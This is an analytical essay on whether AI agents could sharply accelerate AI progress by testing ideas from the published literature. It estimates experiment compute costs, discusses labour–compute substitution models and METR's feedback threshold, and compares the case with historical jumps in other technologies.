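Anthropic reports that its models could speed up a piece of training code about 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. The code trains a small language model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, and nobody had optimized it beforehand. The increase shows that the models have become much better at this kind of work, but Anthropic couldn't make its own training 52 times as fast in the same way. Large training runs, such as that of Llama 3.1, already use too much of their chips' peak speed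 for such a gain.

In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This finding is more informative than a speedup on a test program, because the company can see its own unpublished methods and has full access to its best models. It does not rule out a smaller acceleration or a single gain that soon faded. But if the company's agents had found a large stock of training methods that took little compute to test and worked well together, its pace should have risen more clearly.

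## How testing costs limit the size and speed of a jump

Ideas found in the literature still have to be tested with training runs. In the Tencent retest, Zhao and colleagues trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators for about 16 hours, or about 128 accelerator-hours. At the GPU price used earlier, $2.50 an hour, one run costs about $320. The table applies these figures to 1,000 published ideas and compares the totals with the 30.84 million accelerator-hours Meta used for the final training run of its largest Llama 3.1 model.

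| Search | Accelerator-hours | Cost | Llama 3.1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each idea, one run | 128,000 | $320,000 | 0.004 |
| Each idea, eight runs | 1.0 million | $2.6 million | 0.03 |
| Every pair, one run | 64 million | $160 million | 2.1 |
| Every pair, three runs | 192 million | $480 million | 6.2 |
| Every pair, 16 runs | 1.0 billion | $2.6 billion | 33 |

Zhao and colleagues don't name the make of their accelerators, but each did about 360 trillion operations per second, slightly less than Meta got from each of its H100s, so the accelerator-hours are roughly comparable.

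Testing each idea once takes little compute or time. A laboratory with 8,000 accelerators could test all 1,000 ideas in 16 hours. Testing the 499,500 pairs would take twice the compute of a large final training run, and testing every group of three would take about 690 times the compute of that final run.

But a laboratory could avoid testing every combination by trying all the ideas on its current recipe, keeping the best one, and then trying the rest on the improved recipe. The NanoGPT contestants built on one another's records in a similar way. Twenty rounds would take about 19,800 runs, or 2.5 million accelerator-hours, which is 8% of the Llama run. The same 8,000 accelerators could finish them in two weeks.

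Noise makes this shortcut unreliable. With a standard deviation of 0.21 points between runs, the best of 1,000 useless ideas would appear to gain about 0.68 points by luck. Only one of the 19 modifications in the retest gained more than that. Running every idea eight times would reduce the lucky gain to about 0.24 points but increase the total for the 20 rounds to 20 million hours.

Researchers at large companies also have to ration such runs. Zhao and colleagues tested four of their six promising methods only once at this size. Two more runs of each, eight in total, would have cost about $2,600 at the price above, and they write that this was beyond the study's budget.

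Testing larger models takes much more compute. Zhao and colleagues report that each 3-billion-parameter run took 16 accelerators about three days, nine times the accelerator time of a smaller run. Elsewhere they give a ratio of only 2.5 for a full set of tests, which is what the extra parameters alone would imply, and they don't explain the difference. If a developer increases the training text along with the parameters, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, a model ten times the size of the smaller one needs 100 times as much compute. One run then takes 12,800 accelerator-hours, and testing 1,000 ideas once takes about 40% as much accelerator time as the Llama run. Testing only 20 finalists at that size would take less than 1%, but the laboratory would already have discarded any idea that looked useless in a small model.

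Laboratories have a lot of compute for experiments. METR cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A laboratory with the same split and a final run as large as Llama's would have about 280 million hours for everything else, though most of that already has other uses. Running every pair once would take almost a quarter of the 280 million hours, and running every pair 16 times would take nearly four times the total.

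### What a good ranking saves

Forecasts could make the search of pairs affordable. Suppose the true gains of the 499,500 pairs follow a bell curve, and a laboratory wants to find half of the best 1%. Testing at random, it would have to run half of all the pairs. If a model ranks them first, the laboratory can start at the top of the list:

| Accuracy of the forecasts (R²) | Share of pairs to test | Accelerator-hours, one run each |
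|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 50% | 32 million |
| 0.13 | 17% | 11 million |
| 0.49 | 3% | 2 million |

The two R² values come from the weakest and strongest models in the Kaggle forecasting study described earlier. The better forecasts cut the cost by a factor of 16. The forecasts themselves would cost little by comparison, since 499,500 of them at ten cents each come to about $50,000, the price of about 156 training runs.

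That saving would probably be smaller for pairs of training methods, because the Kaggle forecasts were about single changes. The laboratory would also need to repeat the promising runs to separate real gains from lucky ones.

Models seem to be getting better at choosing what to try. METR cites Anthropic's comparison of its own models with human researchers on AI research decisions. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

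### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more careful thought can make up for fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers (human or AI) soon have too little compute to be useful.

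Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model in which algorithms of quality A improve at the rate:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here K is research compute, L is research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects further progress, and λ allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. F combines the two inputs:

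F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2.58, effective research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and if σ is close to zero, it hardly rises.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two conflicting answers. When they treated compute as a plain quantity, their estimate was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if compute and labour were substitutes.

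But researchers at the frontier may need experiments close to the size of the current best models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could run:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the best models grew so fast, yet companies kept spending a larger share of their money on them. This produced an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

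The second version better describes methods that need large tests, but its data are too weak to settle the matter. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations of companies. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Epoch AI's estimate implies a far higher ratio of research to training compute, though it defines the categories differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect Whitfill and Wu's two estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

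How far AI could speed up its own development depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find that progress could become explosive without more compute as long as φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, explosive progress without more compute requires φ to be greater than 1. They find this implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce explosive progress by themselves.

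In their model, x is a constant. An AI system that predicted large-scale results better than people do would raise x and get more out of the same compute. This ability may be the most useful thing an AI system could learn from the literature, because it would help even if labour and experiments are strict complements.

METR calls these estimates inconclusive and suggests that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either one, experiments are a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also notes that compute for experiments could limit progress, but leaves a full account of its role to later research.

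### Methods that need large tests

A method needs testing at several sizes if its gain changes with scale, and at only one if it doesn't. Testing each idea in the 1.2-billion-parameter run and then in runs with 10 and 100 times as much compute would take about 14,200 hours per idea, 90% of them on the largest run.

Forethought explains how scale dependence can either weaken or strengthen the case for rapid self-improvement. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but only 155-fold for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months when compute grew, but about every 13 months at a fixed scale. This could weaken the case, because an AI system that searched for improvements without more compute might progress more slowly than the historical trend suggests.

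The stronger argument is that larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, though nobody knows how many. The methods that work only at 10²⁷ FLOP could offer more improvement than any set researchers found at smaller scales. More compute can also make good methods easier to recognise. For example, at today's scale, even a badly written Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

An idea that looked useless in a small model in 2019 may therefore deserve another test now, though such a test takes a lot of compute. If an effect is twice as large relative to the noise, researchers need only a quarter as many runs to detect it. But if each run uses ten times as much compute, the effect must be more than about 3.2 times as large relative to the noise for the bigger runs to detect it with less total compute.

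The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that large runs are so important. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs now take place at the true frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many of the effects that a university would miss. Both may be right about the laboratories, in which case the unused ideas most worth testing are those that need more compute than their inventors had but much less than a frontier run.

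Post-training methods may be harder to test on small models, because reinforcement learning teaches little to a model that almost never succeeds at its tasks. Forethought thinks these methods probably depend on scale, though it knows of no measurements that settle this. If it is right, small models would be a poor test of published ideas about reasoning, an area where recent progress has been fast.

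METR also cautions against relying too heavily on past experience. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to build larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small runs, and could test those with little compute.

### Whether one gain would lead to the next

A jump would matter more if the better models it produced then found further improvements. METR's paper works out how strong this feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. It multiplies three quantities:

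return to research × extra research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The points are from Epoch AI's capability index. METR sets the first quantity to 1 because research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the third to 6.5 because the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). One extra point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

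The real figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. METR thinks this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point.

At the threshold, doubling training efficiency would double research productivity. At 9% per point, it would make research about 1.5 times as productive, but in this model the difficulty of finding further improvements would rise by a larger factor. If a laboratory doubled its training efficiency using old papers and then kept its people and compute fixed, its progress would therefore be slower than before the gain.

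The calculation is rough, and METR expects the feedback to strengthen. METR notes that the share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. It therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Progress may also stall if AI improves only the parts that take few resources to test. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces total compute by a factor of 1.8, and even eliminating its compute use would only halve the total. METR calls such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI becomes able to improve the other process too.

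### How many months a gain is worth

A gain in efficiency can be converted into time at the usual rate of progress:

years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly rate)

The table gives the result in months for four of the yearly rates discussed earlier. The slowest rate is Gundlach's estimate with data and model size held fixed, and the fastest is Anson Ho's guess for all methods and data together.

| Gain from the literature | 1.6× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
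|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 41 | 18 | 11 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 59 | 25 | 15 | 12 |

A given gain equals fewer months of progress when the field is already moving faster. The slowest rate is a fair comparison for architecture and optimizers alone. The other three rates are more relevant to a laboratory's overall progress, and at those rates a twofold gain equals four to eight months of progress.

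People outside the laboratory would notice even less, because models also improve through larger training runs. METR cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency triples each year and compute grows 4.5-fold, their combined growth is 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain equals about three months of combined progress, and a tenfold gain about eleven.

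The faster laboratories can release a gain, the more sudden it looks. Suppose a laboratory finds a tenfold efficiency gain in published research, but testing spreads its release evenly over two years. If efficiency would otherwise have tripled each year, it would now rise about 9.5-fold a year. With a new model every three months, each model would be about three months further ahead of the old trend than the one before. Progress would accelerate dramatically, but no single model would be a large jump. A twofold gain spread over the same two years would raise the yearly rate from 3 to 4.2, a difference well within the uncertainty of the published estimates.

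A laboratory could make the gain look more sudden by saving its improvements for one large training run. The Llama run took about 80 days on 16,000 GPUs, so improvements found after such a run has started may have to wait for the next one anyway. But a failed run is harder to diagnose when many methods are new, which is a reason to introduce them gradually.

### How often technologies have jumped

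The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common large jumps are. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarises AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier path, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. These jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average, but happened only about once per thousand years of each trend.

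Even these figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts (2015) therefore warns against treating the survey as a rigorous estimate of how often jumps occur. A separate post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies. If a third of the 12 met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post assumes, the share would be 8% of the technologies.

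Grace also found more discontinuities in some kinds of trend than in others, with an average of 4.6 of any size in features of products, such as the size of ships, but only 0.7 in other trends. Training efficiency is closer to the second group, since developers work hard to improve it and save money whenever they succeed. The survey's two AI trends, in image recognition and computer chess, were also fairly smooth. The largest jump Grace mentions in chess was equal to about four years of progress.

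Two of the large jumps resemble the sudden use of capabilities that had built up over time. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, so years of improvement showed up in the record at once. AI research agents might cross a similar threshold if they became reliable enough to use thousands of ideas that had been too expensive for people to test. The other jump came from the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was around one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. Training efficiency differs from both cases because smaller gains are already useful, and laboratories have always had a reason to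 pursue them.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the time of at least one such change, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. In superconductors, for example, a new family of materials raised the highest working temperature from about 30 to over 90 kelvin within a year or so, and to around 125 by 1988. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden gain from old papers would give reason to expect further fast progress, especially if the gain came from a new method that led to others rather than from a one-time collection of small savings.
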